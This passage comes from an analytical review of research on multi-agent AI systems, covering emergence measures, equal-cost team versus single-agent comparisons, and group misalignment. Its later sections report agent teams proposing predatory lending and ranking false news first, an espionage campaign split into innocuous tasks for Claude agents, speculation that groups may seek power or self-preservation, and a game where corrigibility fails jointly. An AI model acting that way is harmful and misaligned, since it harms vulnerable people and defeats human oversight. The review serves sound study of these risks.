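The three prompts did not differ significantly in how often groups won. Successful games end early and leave shorter logs, so to test whether synergy helped, Riedl used only the first ten rounds and reweighted the data to allow for the 23% of games that had already finished. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success alone, but the two in combination did (p = 0.014). Riedl interprets this to mean that a group needs redundancy to keep its members working towards the same total and synergy to make their contributions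 complementary. The evidence that the third prompt improved performance by increasing synergy is weaker, because that estimate narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053).

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, running 100 groups per prompt with each model. Llama 3.1 8B won between 5.5% and 14% of its games, while Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 won between 51% and 75%. The combined whole-minus-parts test was significant for Llama 70B and Qwen3, but not for Gemini or the smaller Llama. Qwen3 agents often got stuck in endless reasoning. An agent that had seen "too low" after guessing 8 and "too high" after guessing 9 would reread the instructions looking for a whole number in between, without accounting for changes in the other agents' guesses. Riedl had to add a line telling agents to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it. All these models are at least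 a year old, so newer ones may handle the game differently.

Riedl states that the study does not try to show that a group beats one agent. Such a result would be surprising in this game, because a single agent choosing the total itself could find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses by halving the range each time. The game is hard because ten agents who can't see each other each choose part of the total.

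### Should every claim of emergence meet this standard?

Riedl and Rosas make a good case that the word "emergence" needs tighter rules. Boiko and colleagues applied the word to Coscientist without specifying which parts lacked the ability or what they were comparing. Any of the requirements in the proposed standard could expose a weak claim. Researchers would have to specify the parts, outcome, time interval and redundancy formula. Riedl and Rosas also ask them to try a second formula, use a suitable shuffled control, and check that their software gives the right answer on simple cases such as exclusive-or.

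The difficulty is that researchers have not agreed on how to define the decomposition. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 competing approaches. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, prove that no decomposition can have all three of these properties of ordinary mutual information: no part is ever negative, relabelling the outcomes changes nothing, and the chain rule holds, which lets one add up information about an outcome piece by piece.

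Whether a system shows any synergy can depend on the formula. Suppose two independent agents each hold a random bit and repeat it at the next step. Together they carry 2 bits of information about their joint future, most naturally described as 1 unique bit each. Williams and Beer's formula compares only how much information each agent carries about each outcome, so it counts 1 bit as redundant. The equations then leave no unique information and 1 bit of synergy. Liardi and colleagues discuss this flaw, which critics noticed soon after 2010, and describe a version with two time series that looks much like Riedl's first test. Riedl used Williams and Beer's formula in the main analysis. The check with minimum mutual information doesn't remove the problem, because that formula has the same flaw.

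Riedl calls minimum mutual information the more conservative choice because it tends to overestimate redundancy. The equations point the other way. Rearranging them gives

synergy = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I(X₁; Y) − I(X₂; Y) + redundant,

so for the same data, each extra bit of redundancy adds a bit of synergy. Comparison with shuffled copies reduces the damage if the copies have the same inflated synergy, which depends on how the shuffle treats each agent's habits.

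Riedl sorted each agent's guesses into only two categories, high and low, because finer categories need more data. Kannan and Tegnér (2014), in *On the Theory and Algorithm for rigorous discretization*, warn that such choices change the results. *A behavior-environment information loop drives sensory navigation* (2026) points out that coarse categories tend to understate how much information flows between two things. But coarse categories can also create synergy. For example, agent A picks a number from 0 to 3 at random, agent B reports whether it is odd, and the outcome is whether A picked 1 or 2. A's number determines the outcome by itself. If we record only whether A's number was low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3), neither this record nor B's report alone carries any information about the outcome, but together they determine it, so a full bit of synergy has appeared.

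Riedl tried three categories as a check, and the result depended on the baseline. With trends removed, pairwise synergy was significant under the plain and persona prompts but not when agents thought about the others. With the simple guessing program as the baseline, it was significant only when they thought about the others. Riedl considers the second baseline stricter and attributes the nonsignificant result under the first to sparse data. Riedl may be right, but the test is harder to trust when two reasonable baselines give opposite results.

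A full decomposition has 4 parts for two sources, 18 for three, 7,579 for five and about 7.8 million for six, and the amount of data needed also grows. *Partial information decomposition for mixed discrete and continuous random variables* (2024) reports considerably more bias with three sources than with two in tests on simple logic gates. Studies of ten agents therefore have to rely on pairs, triplets or summary scores, which can miss synergy among larger subsets.

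Riedl and Rosas accept most of these limits. They say that the theory doesn't determine which parts, outcome, time interval or formula to use, and that simpler measures remain useful. They recommend the decomposition as a vocabulary where nobody can calculate it. This is sensible, but it weakens the claim to offer a precise criterion that evidence could refute. The reporting rules seem worth adopting now, but a requirement to demonstrate synergy would make many verdicts depend on a disputed formula.

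The standard is also generous in what it counts as synergy. In discussing people who work with AI, Riedl and Rosas include cases where the AI's prompting brings out knowledge the person already had. By the same reasoning, a planner would produce synergy if its question led a coder to use information it already had, even though a better prompt to the coder alone might have had the same effect.

### A lock with two keys

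A system can have undisputed synergy without having an aim. If a bank vault opens only when two people both turn their keys, and each does so independently half the time, the vault opens 25% of the time and the uncertainty about whether it opens is 0.81 bits. Knowing whether one key was turned removes 0.31 bits of that uncertainty, and knowing about both removes all of it. Williams and Beer's formula gives 0.50 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas work through the same rule with another measure and get 0.31 bits. Any formula that never makes redundancy negative gives at least 0.19 bits.

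The lock passes the whole-minus-parts test, but it isn't trying to do anything. If someone rewires it so that turning both keys jams the door, the door will jam every time. The rows of random bits whose number of 1s tends to stay even or stay odd also pass, as do simulated flocks of birds that follow three simple rules about their neighbours. In each case the parts jointly carry information about what happens next, but the test doesn't show that they would change their behaviour to protect an outcome.

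The guessing groups adjust to feedback, and Riedl describes their behaviour under the third prompt as goal-directed. But the experimenter had written the goal of helping the group reach the total into every agent's prompt, and the group added a way of dividing up the work.

An aim could also exist without synergy. Suppose the three components of the refund system all read the same log, and any one component's messages predict next month's payments as well as the messages of all three together. The synergy about payments is then zero. The components might still respond to a new rule by finding another way to withhold money, and the causal test could detect that.

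Synergy may be most useful for deciding where to run the causal test. If the components' messages predict the payments only in combination, someone auditing the components one at a time will miss the pattern. The causal test could then show whether that pattern serves an aim.

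## Comparing a system with its components at equal cost

Finding a lot of synergy in a group's log doesn't show that the group does its job better than one agent would. The obvious test is to run both and compare the results, but a higher score for the group proves little by itself. A system of four models usually makes more calls than one model does, so it reads and writes more text and gets more attempts. It may also have tools or documents that the single model lacked. Any of these advantages can raise the group's score without the models helping each other.

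If a team solves 60 tasks with 4 million tokens and one agent solves 45 with 1 million, the next step is to give the agent the other 3 million. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose a "collaboration gain" that builds this in:

Γ = Φ_M / Φ_S,

where Φ_M is the team's performance and Φ_S is the best that a single agent can do with the same total resources. If the agent solves 58 tasks with the full 4 million tokens, Γ is 60/58, or about 1.03. The unfair comparison would have given 60/45, or 1.33.

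Nobody knows the best a single agent can do. Researchers can compare the system only with the best version they have tried, so Γ tends to come out too high. The ratio also depends heavily on the starting point. A rise from 5% to 10% gives a Γ of 2, while a rise from 90% to 99% gives 1.1, even though it removes nine out of ten errors.

### What to hold fixed and what to remove

A fair comparison could go like this:

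1. Fix the tasks, the scoring rule and the point at which a run ends before seeing any results.
2. Choose a unit of cost. Tokens, calls, money and hours can give different winners. Three agents that each read a 10,000-token file have read 30,000 tokens before any of them starts to think, and a budget that covers only thinking ignores this.
3. Give the baselines the same models, tools, documents and total budget as the team, and take as much care over their prompts. The solo loop and the pooled copies are both needed, because a team can beat one and lose to the other.
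4. Run every version several times on the same tasks.
5. Remove one part of the team at a time, and let the remaining parts spend what it used to cost.

Here is what the last step might show for an imaginary team with a planner, two coders and a checker:

| Version, all with 4 million tokens | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Full team | 60 |
| The coders can't see each other's messages | 57 |
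| Every agent gets the same general prompt | 59 |
| A random choice replaces the checker | 44 |
| One agent in a loop with the same tools | 58 |

The checker clearly matters here, while special prompts for each role make little difference. The last row gives little reason to think that the group matters at all, since a gap of two tasks in 100 is well within chance. Removing parts one at a time can also mislead. If two checkers catch the same mistakes, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both might ruin the result.

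When comparing tendencies, such as how often a system breaks a rule, the number of actions has to match as well. An agent with a 1% chance of breaking a rule at each action will break it at least once in about 39% of runs with 50 actions, and in about 87% of runs with 200. A team that takes four times as many actions as a single agent would therefore look far less obedient, even if its members were no more likely to break the rule at each action.

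### Five arrangements, 260 configurations

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to hold prompts, tools and computation fixed while changing only how the agents worked together. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent: the agents work separately, and the scaffold joins their answers together.
- Centralised: one agent hands out the work and checks what comes back.
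- Decentralised: the agents debate with each other.
- Hybrid: a central agent is in charge, but the others can also exchange some messages directly.

The comparison covered 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. The last two sets used only eight of the models because Anthropic had withdrawn one. The single agent got extra rounds of reasoning to make up for the team's parallel work.

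| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (+80.8%) | +57% |
| Web navigation | 31.8% | 34.7% (+9.2%) | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (+5.6%) | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (+1.7%) | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (−2.1%) | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (−39.1%) | −70.0% |

The figures in brackets and in the last column are relative to the single agent's score, so the 9.2% gain for decentralised teams on web navigation is less than three percentage points.

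The logs show why the finance and planning results differed so much. In planning, an agent can make a wall in Minecraft in three moves, by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting. One centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although every agent could already see the inventory. In finance, by contrast, one agent could read regulatory news while others went through company filings and assessed the effect on operations.

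Kim and colleagues attribute the losses partly to splitting the token budget among agents. Every kind of system had an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but a single agent took about 7 turns and a hybrid team about 44. The single agent therefore had roughly 670 tokens per turn, while the team had roughly 110 and used much of that on messages between its agents.

Kim and colleagues' other explanation is that errors spread. By a measure based on the logs, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, but the share of tasks that teams got wrong was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. Error amplification also had no significant effect on performance once they controlled for other features of the teams (p = 0.66). The split budget seems better supported than the spread of errors. Judging by the Minecraft logs, though, there may be a simpler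 explanation, which is that some tasks can't be divided among agents.

Their most robust result is that teams help less when the single agent is already good. Adding agents tended to lower performance when the single agent's success rate was above about 45%. Teams didn't always help below that rate, either. The single agent completed only 34.4% of the command-line tasks, and centralised teams still did 19.2% worse.

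It isn't clear that the single agents and the teams used equal numbers of tokens. By the study's efficiency figures, a single agent achieved about five times as many successes per token as a hybrid team, while their success rates were almost the same. The hybrid teams must therefore have used nearly five times as many tokens, perhaps because these figures include tokens beyond those used for reasoning. If token use was unequal, the losses on planning are even more striking and the gains on finance less so.

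The independent teams are also a weak version of pooled copies, because the scaffold joined their answers together without a vote. A decentralised team that beats them may owe its advantage to voting, debate, or both. For software fixing and command-line work, each configuration ran only 20 tasks, so the results are uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

### Can messages only lose information?

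*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, by Tran and Kiela, gives a mathematical argument that a team shouldn't outperform a single agent with the same budget. Let C be everything the single agent has in front of it, and M the messages that the team's members write on the basis of C. By the data processing inequality, M can't carry more information about the right answer than C does. Anyone who has C could write the same messages and answer exactly as the team would, so the best possible use of C is at least as good as the best possible use of M.

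Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require chaining several facts, with four models from three families. These are the average scores for the single agent, a team that passes its work down a line, and a team that debates:

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debating team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

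A limit of 100 tokens left no version enough room for useful reasoning. Above that, the single agent did better on average, but the debating team nearly matched it at 10,000 tokens. Systems with the same limit can also use different numbers of tokens. With a limit of 1,000, the sequential team running on Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about twice as much reasoning as the single agent but got fewer answers right.

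Of 1,175 questions, the Gemini agent and the team both got 265 right, only the agent got another 124, and only the team got another 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and things in its reasoning, which sometimes helped it reach the right answer but more often led it away from the question. But two single agents with slightly different prompts would also disagree on some questions, so the 72 questions that only the team got right don't show that it had an ability the agent lacked.

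The inequality is correct, but it compares a reader who has only the messages with one who has only the original material. If the last member of the team has both, no information is lost, because I(Y; C, M) = I(Y; C). The inequality also does not account for tokens. It measures the information available to an ideal reader, and a language model may fail to use much of a long document in its prompt.

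Tran and Kiela tested that last point by damaging the prompt. When they replaced 30% of its tokens with random ones, the single agent was still ahead, but at 70% the sequential team was clearly better. Masking tokens had a similar effect. When they deleted tokens or added irrelevant sentences, the single agent kept at least a small lead even at the heaviest level of damage. These tests used one fairly small model, Qwen3-30B.

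*PACE* (2026) gives two conditions for the argument to apply in practice: the total reasoning budget is constant, and the single agent doesn't get worse as its context grows. It adds that the limit may not apply to teams on tasks that need separate contexts, tools running in parallel or code running in isolation. A search result, for example, is new information, so M no longer depends on C alone. A fair comparison would then give the single agent the same searches.

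### The cost of reading and the cost of handing over

The condition about long contexts can be measured. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) compares the drawbacks of two ways to do a long task. A single agent makes more mistakes as its record of the task grows. A chain of fresh agents avoids this, but each handover note may leave something out.

They measure unreliability as −ln(1 − e), where e is the chance of failing at a step. This is close to e when e is small, and the values for successive steps add up. Suppose it rises by λ with every token in the context, each step adds k tokens, a handover note has s tokens, and each handover costs h. By step t, the single agent is carrying k(t − 1) − s more tokens than a fresh agent would. Adding up the extra cost over L steps and comparing it with L − 1 handovers shows that a fresh agent for every step does better when

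L > 2(h + λs)/(λk).

Their example is an agent that checks a ledger. With λ = 0.000005, k = 400, s = 300 and h = 0.02, the right-hand side is 21.5, so one agent should handle ledgers of up to 21 transactions and a chain should handle longer ones. A fresh agent fails about 1% of the time at each step, while the single agent's failure rate reaches 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the 100th. Handing over at every step is still wasteful, and for long ledgers the best number of steps per agent is about √(2h/(λk)), which here is between four and five.

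Those numbers are only illustrative, but Anchan and Sen also tested the idea with the small open model gpt-oss-20b on computer-generated ledgers. They measured both costs separately and predicted that a chain of agents with five steps each would start to win at about 10 transactions. The chain won at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time. They didn't test ledgers with fewer than 20 transactions, so they didn't observe the point at which the chain starts to win.

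This is good evidence that dividing a task can help at equal cost, but weaker evidence that using a group of agents can. All the agents in the chain run on the same model, and one agent that periodically clears its context and continues from its own notes would count as the same system. Anchan and Sen make this point about separate branches of a task, where they call the second agent "incidental".

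In an earlier experiment, they put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text before some arithmetic problems. The model's arithmetic hardly changed, but the share of responses without the required separate answer line rose from zero to 25.5%. Most of these responses still contained the right number. A team could score better on such a task just because every handover repeats the instructions, so the single agent's scaffold should repeat them too.

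Anchan and Sen also describe a large gain in a study by Jwalapuram and colleagues, on a task about investors' transactions buried in long price tables. A team designed by experts, with separate agents for each investor, raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5. The team cost about 16% more than the baseline, which pooled several answers from the same model. Six frameworks that build teams automatically gained at most 6.6 points and cost two to five times as much. The experts had decided in advance how to divide the task, and ordinary code directed the agents, so people deserve much of the credit. The same design raised GPT-4o's score only from 22.1 to 22.6.

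### A swarm that looks for software flaws

The experiments that produced eighteen identical branch names also included a search for security flaws. Anthropic gave 45 agents a machine each, a shared forum and the same instruction to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's finds, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic sent independent agents to search assigned parts of the code. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the results were:

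| | Flaws found | Tokens | Tokens per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm | 266 | 27 million | about 100,000 |
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | about 310,000 |

The swarm found nearly 13 times as many flaws as the independent agents, but it had about four times as many tokens. It could also search anywhere, while the independent agents had to focus on the core code of each project. Roughly half of the swarm's finds were outside the core code. Dividing all of the swarm's tokens by the number of flaws it found in the core code gives about 200,000 tokens per flaw. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable on core code, which seems reasonable, because the independent agents found only 21 flaws and chance could account for the difference.

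Only 12 flaws appeared in both lists, a small share of the 266 but over half of what the independent agents found. This overlap can be used to estimate the total number of flaws, as biologists use the overlap between two catches to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The swarm found 12 of the independent agents' 21 flaws in the core code, and about 133 flaws there altogether. If it found the same share of all the flaws there, the core code held roughly 133 × 21/12, or 230. That is probably too low, since both methods find the easy flaws first. The lists differ so much partly because there were many flaws left to find.

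The swarm therefore found many flaws in places the other agents weren't searching, but there is little evidence that it was more efficient in the same code. The experiment also can't show that cooperation produced the wider reach, because the swarm differed in its freedom to choose where to look, its budget, its forum and its reviews all at once. It lacked a baseline of 45 agents with the same freedom and 27 million tokens, but no forum. Cooperation may well have helped, since Anthropic reports that the swarm's agents built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. The model mattered too, as a swarm running on Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

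Agents that search for flaws hardly depend on each other's work. To test agents that do depend on each other, Anthropic told swarms of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. Some swarms formed their own teams, some had prescribed roles, and some had a chief executive. All the games were bad, and how a swarm was organized made little difference.

The models differed in how they coordinated. In swarms of 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few became part of the game, often because they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes accepted. This is progress in coordination, but no single agent built the same game for 12 hours or with the same number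 of tokens, so we can't tell whether a swarm does better than one agent given the same resources.

### When each member has some of the facts

A group ought to have an advantage when its members know different things. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts that every member has favour the wrong choice, and the decisive facts are split among the members. Anthropic gave such tasks to groups of four agents, which could discuss the options before voting for one of two job candidates, investments or properties.

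Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models chose correctly between 17% and 36% of the time, worse than a coin toss, because discussion kept returning to the misleading facts that all the agents had. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

The argument about lost information applies fully here, since the group has to decide using only what its members choose to mention. The single agent had all the facts, which may not be possible in practice because they may be confidential or spread across different companies. When the facts can be shared, the scaffold can avoid the loss by copying every member's facts into one prompt instead of relying on discussion.

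These groups also show why a poor result is weak evidence about aims. If a group picks the worse candidate four times out of five, rearranging which facts everyone shares should reverse its choices, even though their consistency might lead an observer to suspect that the group wanted that outcome.

### A network where hardly anyone replies

Members of a group can also fail to exchange facts because they never answer each other. MoltBook is a social network with more than two million AI agents, which post and comment without anyone assigning them tasks. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put questions to the network through agents that posed as ordinary members.

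The hardest questions were 2,158 from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level problems. GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% correctly on its own and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%. On MoltBook, at least one comment had the right answer for 0.19% of the questions, and the discussion as a whole reached it for 0.14%. These rates are so low mainly because 98.4% of the posts got no comments. On the 35 posts that got comments, the discussions were right 8.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% and 20.0% for the two models alone on the same questions.

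The other two tests were much easier. In one, a post asked a primary-school arithmetic question, and other agents supplied the necessary facts in separate comments. Of 103 such posts, 93 got no reply from the network's own agents. In the other, agents only had to read the last number in a thread and post the next one. Thirty-five of 50 threads got no reply, and only 6 of the 17 replies continued the count correctly.

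This was not a comparison at equal cost, since most of the two million agents used no compute on the questions. The test mainly measures whether agents tend to reply when nobody has told them to. But they seem capable of answering when they try, since 11 of the 12 comments that attempted the arithmetic got it right by combining facts from different agents. Li and colleagues conclude that a large number of agents isn't enough for collective intelligence, and that seems right. Their results don't show how well the same agents would do if a scaffold made them read and answer each other.

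### Which change repaired the group

When adding such a scaffold improves a group's results, it is still unclear which part of the scaffold helped. To find out, Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, tests "institutions", meaning rules about who sees what, which reports count, and how the group records them. Han compares each rule both with a baseline that makes the same number of calls, often with a stronger model, and with a version that keeps all the steps but deliberately disables the mechanism that is supposed to make the rule work.

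Suppose a system for checking reports raises a group's accuracy from 40% to 70%. If checking the reports against the wrong documents still raises it to 65%, only 5 points of the gain come from the checking. The other 25 must come from something else, such as the extra calls or a tidier prompt.

One of Han's tasks has 12 possible answers and 16 cards, each with a clue such as "neither K nor E". Workers copy their cards into records, the scaffold checks each record against the card, and a final model answers from the combined table. What changed the result was how many of the decisive clues reached that table:

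| Workers and cards | Decisive clues in the table | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 workers with 2 cards each | 36% | 26% |
| 3 workers with 4 cards each | 76% | 96% |
| 4 workers with 4 cards each | 100% | 100% |

When all 16 cards were covered and each model made five calls, a model with 8 billion parameters and access to the table beat a 70-billion-parameter model without it by 58 percentage points. The larger model reasons better, but it lacked the information in the table.

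In another experiment, Han inserted one report that had the right format but misstated its card. Checking reports against the cards gave an accuracy 50 points higher than checking only their format. After the check against the cards, the final model's prompt was identical to one that had never contained the false report, so the gain can't have come from better wording or extra thought.

In a simulation where reporters could gain by lying, penalties had no effect when nobody could verify the reports. Han tried to get language models to lie in the same way, but they reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions, so the results about penalties apply only to the simulated reporters. In another test, auditing a quarter of the simulated reporters' statements raised a language model's accuracy from 46.7% to 80.0%, while presenting the accepted statements in a different form made no detectable difference.

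Han matched the number of calls but not tokens, so some of the winning groups may still have used more tokens. The advantage also depended on the model. In three of these artificial tasks, DeepSeek V3.2 benefited greatly from valid rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro could do part of the work without them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing because it could already work out the same things from the raw reports. Each kind of trial was run only ten times, but the pattern fits Kim and colleagues' finding that a team adds less when the single agent is already good.

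## When a group does what its members would not do alone

A team of agents can behave differently from a single agent even when it solves no more tasks. It might break a rule that each of its models would keep, or settle on an outcome that none of them prefers. Hammond and colleagues distinguish emergent goals from emergent capabilities. They suggest that groups of advanced agents might come to seek power, preserve themselves or compete with other groups, because doing so can be useful to a group even when it is useless to its members. There are now several experiments and at least one serious incident to examine.

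### A consultancy and a software team

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams of agents running on the same model. Ten tasks were requests for business advice, based on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% in 18 months. Its data show that it earns most from poorer households and some minority communities, who often extend or refinance their loans. This task was based on Countrywide Financial's $335 million settlement over discriminatory lending.

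In the consultancy team, managers, specialists and interns emailed each other, and one agent wrote the final proposal. The second task was to recommend 50 news articles from a collection in which false stories tended to get more views. The third was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging them. For both of these tasks, a project manager divided the work among coding agents, who approved each other's changes.

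The single agents were a fairly strong baseline. In the consultancy tasks, each one received the list of roles and was told to simulate a discussion between them before writing its report. In the software tasks, each one got extra rounds of work.

Seven models graded the consultancy proposals from 1 to 7, and Shen and colleagues averaged the grades and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. The models based the business grade on the criteria of consulting competitions, such as whether the advice was specific and how much value it created. They based the ethics grade on the constitution that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, so it measures how well a proposal follows the developer's own standard. For the software, instead of using graders, Shen and colleagues ran it and measured either views and the share of false articles, or cost per patient and the share of sepsis cases missed.

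This table gives the team's average score minus the single agent's:

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News articles | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents in all three settings. The bank's request produced one of the largest gaps. In a summary of the study, Shen and colleagues report that the single agent scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed financial health programmes instead. The team proposed using low-income postcodes to find customers and offering them automatic refinancing, and it included a plan for defending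 the scheme to regulators.

Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earns a high ethics grade, but leaving out refusals only reduced the gap from 2.92 points to 2.27 on the seven-point scale. Human raters also scored single agents higher, giving them an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38. They judged 74 proposals by what would happen if a company carried them out, without knowing whether a team had written them. Only one person rated each proposal, so the study cannot measure agreement between raters.

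The gap depends heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much like Opus 4.1, but with Opus 4.5 the gap almost disappeared in two of the three settings. OpenAI's models showed no general gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics with or without a team, and teams running on GPT-5-mini often failed to format their emails correctly. The team's structure mattered much less. Across 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, the main influence on ethics was the share of agents whose prompts told them to ignore it.

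### A new aim or a lost constraint?

Shen and colleagues give two main explanations, based on reading the agents' messages. The first is that dividing the work narrowed what each agent thought about. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, did the work without objecting. The second is that objections didn't spread through the group. Some agents ignored emails that raised concerns and then stopped writing to the agents who had sent them. Others added a caveat to a harmful proposal when they could have rejected it.

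Excluding objectors can lower a team's refusal rate even if each agent behaves as it would alone. Suppose each of five agents would refuse a request 60% of the time, independently, and the team produces a proposal unless all five refuse. The team then refuses only 0.6^5, or about 8%, of the time. A client who asked five separate copies and accepted any proposal would get the same result. That comparison would be a useful baseline, but the study didn't include it.

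One pair of runs on the news task shows in detail how a constraint can get lost. The single agent ranked articles by

engagement × (1 − 0.7 × risk of misinformation).

With engagement at 0.8, an article with a risk of 0.1 scores 0.74 and one with a risk of 0.9 scores 0.30. The team's documentation also promised to minimise misinformation, but a different agent wrote the ranking code, which used

0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence.

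With confidence at 0.8, an article with a misinformation score of 0.1 gets 0.31 and one with a score of 0.9 gets 0.87, so the code put the most suspect articles first. False stories made up 88% of the team's recommendations and 20% of the single agent's. The team's articles also got more views, 4.1 million compared with 2.7 million for the single agent's.

The team's formula doesn't include views or engagement, so the higher business score, in this run at least, was an accident of the data and not a sign that the team was pursuing views. The formula would suit choosing articles for a fact-checker to examine, and perhaps an agent confused that job with recommending articles to readers. If an experimenter made accurate stories the most popular, a team pursuing views would switch to them, while this code would keep recommending false stories and lose its audience.

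The consultancy is a harder case, because its proposals did serve the client's profits. But the client had asked for profit, so the team didn't invent that aim. The change was in how much an ethical limit counted against it. A small experiment by Hammond and colleagues suggests that limits can fade without anyone opposing them. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles. By the eighth rewrite, the share of factual questions the model could answer from the text had fallen from about 96% to under 60%.

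A lost constraint seems to explain Shen and colleagues' results better than a new aim does. An experimenter could test this by writing the ethical constraint into every agent's instructions and seeing whether the gap closes. Another test would be to give a single agent only one narrow part of the job. If that agent also leaves ethics out, the model would do alone what the group does, provided it sees only part of the task.

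People can exploit this weakness on purpose. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a hacking group that used Claude to split an espionage campaign into tasks that looked harmless, then gave those tasks to other Claude agents. None of these agents needed to know about the campaign for it to serve the hackers' aim.

### A bias that appears on the third turn

A group can also settle on something that nobody asked for. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied this with a naming game. In the standard version, 24 agents run on the same model. Software repeatedly picks two at random, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points; otherwise both lose 50. Each agent sees its own last five rounds but isn't told that it belongs to a population.

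All the populations came to agree on a single letter, usually within about 15 rounds, and so did populations of 200. Some letters won far more often than others, whereas a fair choice would have made each equally likely to win. The order of the list can't explain this, because it was random every time. Some models had favourite letters from the start, but individual Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents had no detectable preference on their first turn, and their populations still favoured certain letters.

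Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in a simpler game with two letters, Q and M. These are the results for Llama 3.1:

| Turn | Chance that an agent chooses M |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% |
| 2 | 48.7% |
| 3 | 56.3% |

Agents that matched almost always kept their letter, and those that didn't match almost always switched. The bias came from how agents responded to certain histories. An agent that had played M against Q, then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. After the reverse history, Q against M and then M against Q, an unbiased agent would choose Q equally often, but this model chose it only 45% of the time. Once M was slightly more common, agents that chose it matched more often and kept it, which made it even more common.

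So each agent already had the bias, but it did not show while the agent's memory was empty. An experimenter could find it by giving one agent a made-up history, without running a population. The result is emergent compared with a single call to an agent with an empty memory, but not compared with a single agent given the right prompt.

The difficulty is finding the right prompt. With two letters, each round can go four ways, so there are 4^5 = 1,024 possible five-round histories. With ten letters, each round can go 100 ways, so there are 10 billion. Running the population is a practical way to discover which histories matter, so Flint Ashery and colleagues have good reason to recommend testing groups as well as individuals.

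They also measured how many stubborn agents it takes to overturn a convention. After a population had agreed on one letter, they added agents that always used the other. Theoretical models predict that the stubborn agents must make up between 10% and 40% of the population, and an earlier experiment with people found about 25%. For language models, the share ranged from 2% with Llama 3, or one agent in a population of 48, to 67% with Llama 2. Replacing the letter that a population naturally favoured took more agents than replacing the other. Llama 3.1 populations that began with the less favoured letter abandoned it even without stubborn agents.

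This doesn't show that the group has a goal, although it looks a little like a group returning to one after a disturbance, because a marble with no goal also rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. The experiment provides no evidence that the agents would change their behavior to keep their convention if choosing it began to have different effects.

*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) raises another objection. The naming game is well known, so the models may have learned from their training data how it is supposed to end. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the strength and direction of the bias differ between models, which is hard to attribute to leakage alone. Leakage is a better explanation for the agents' agreement than for their choice of letter, because a model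 could have read that players converge, but this wouldn't lead it to prefer M.

### Two agents that would each wait for permission

An agent is corrigible if it lets people oversee it, correct it and switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that corrigible agents can stop being corrigible when they act together.

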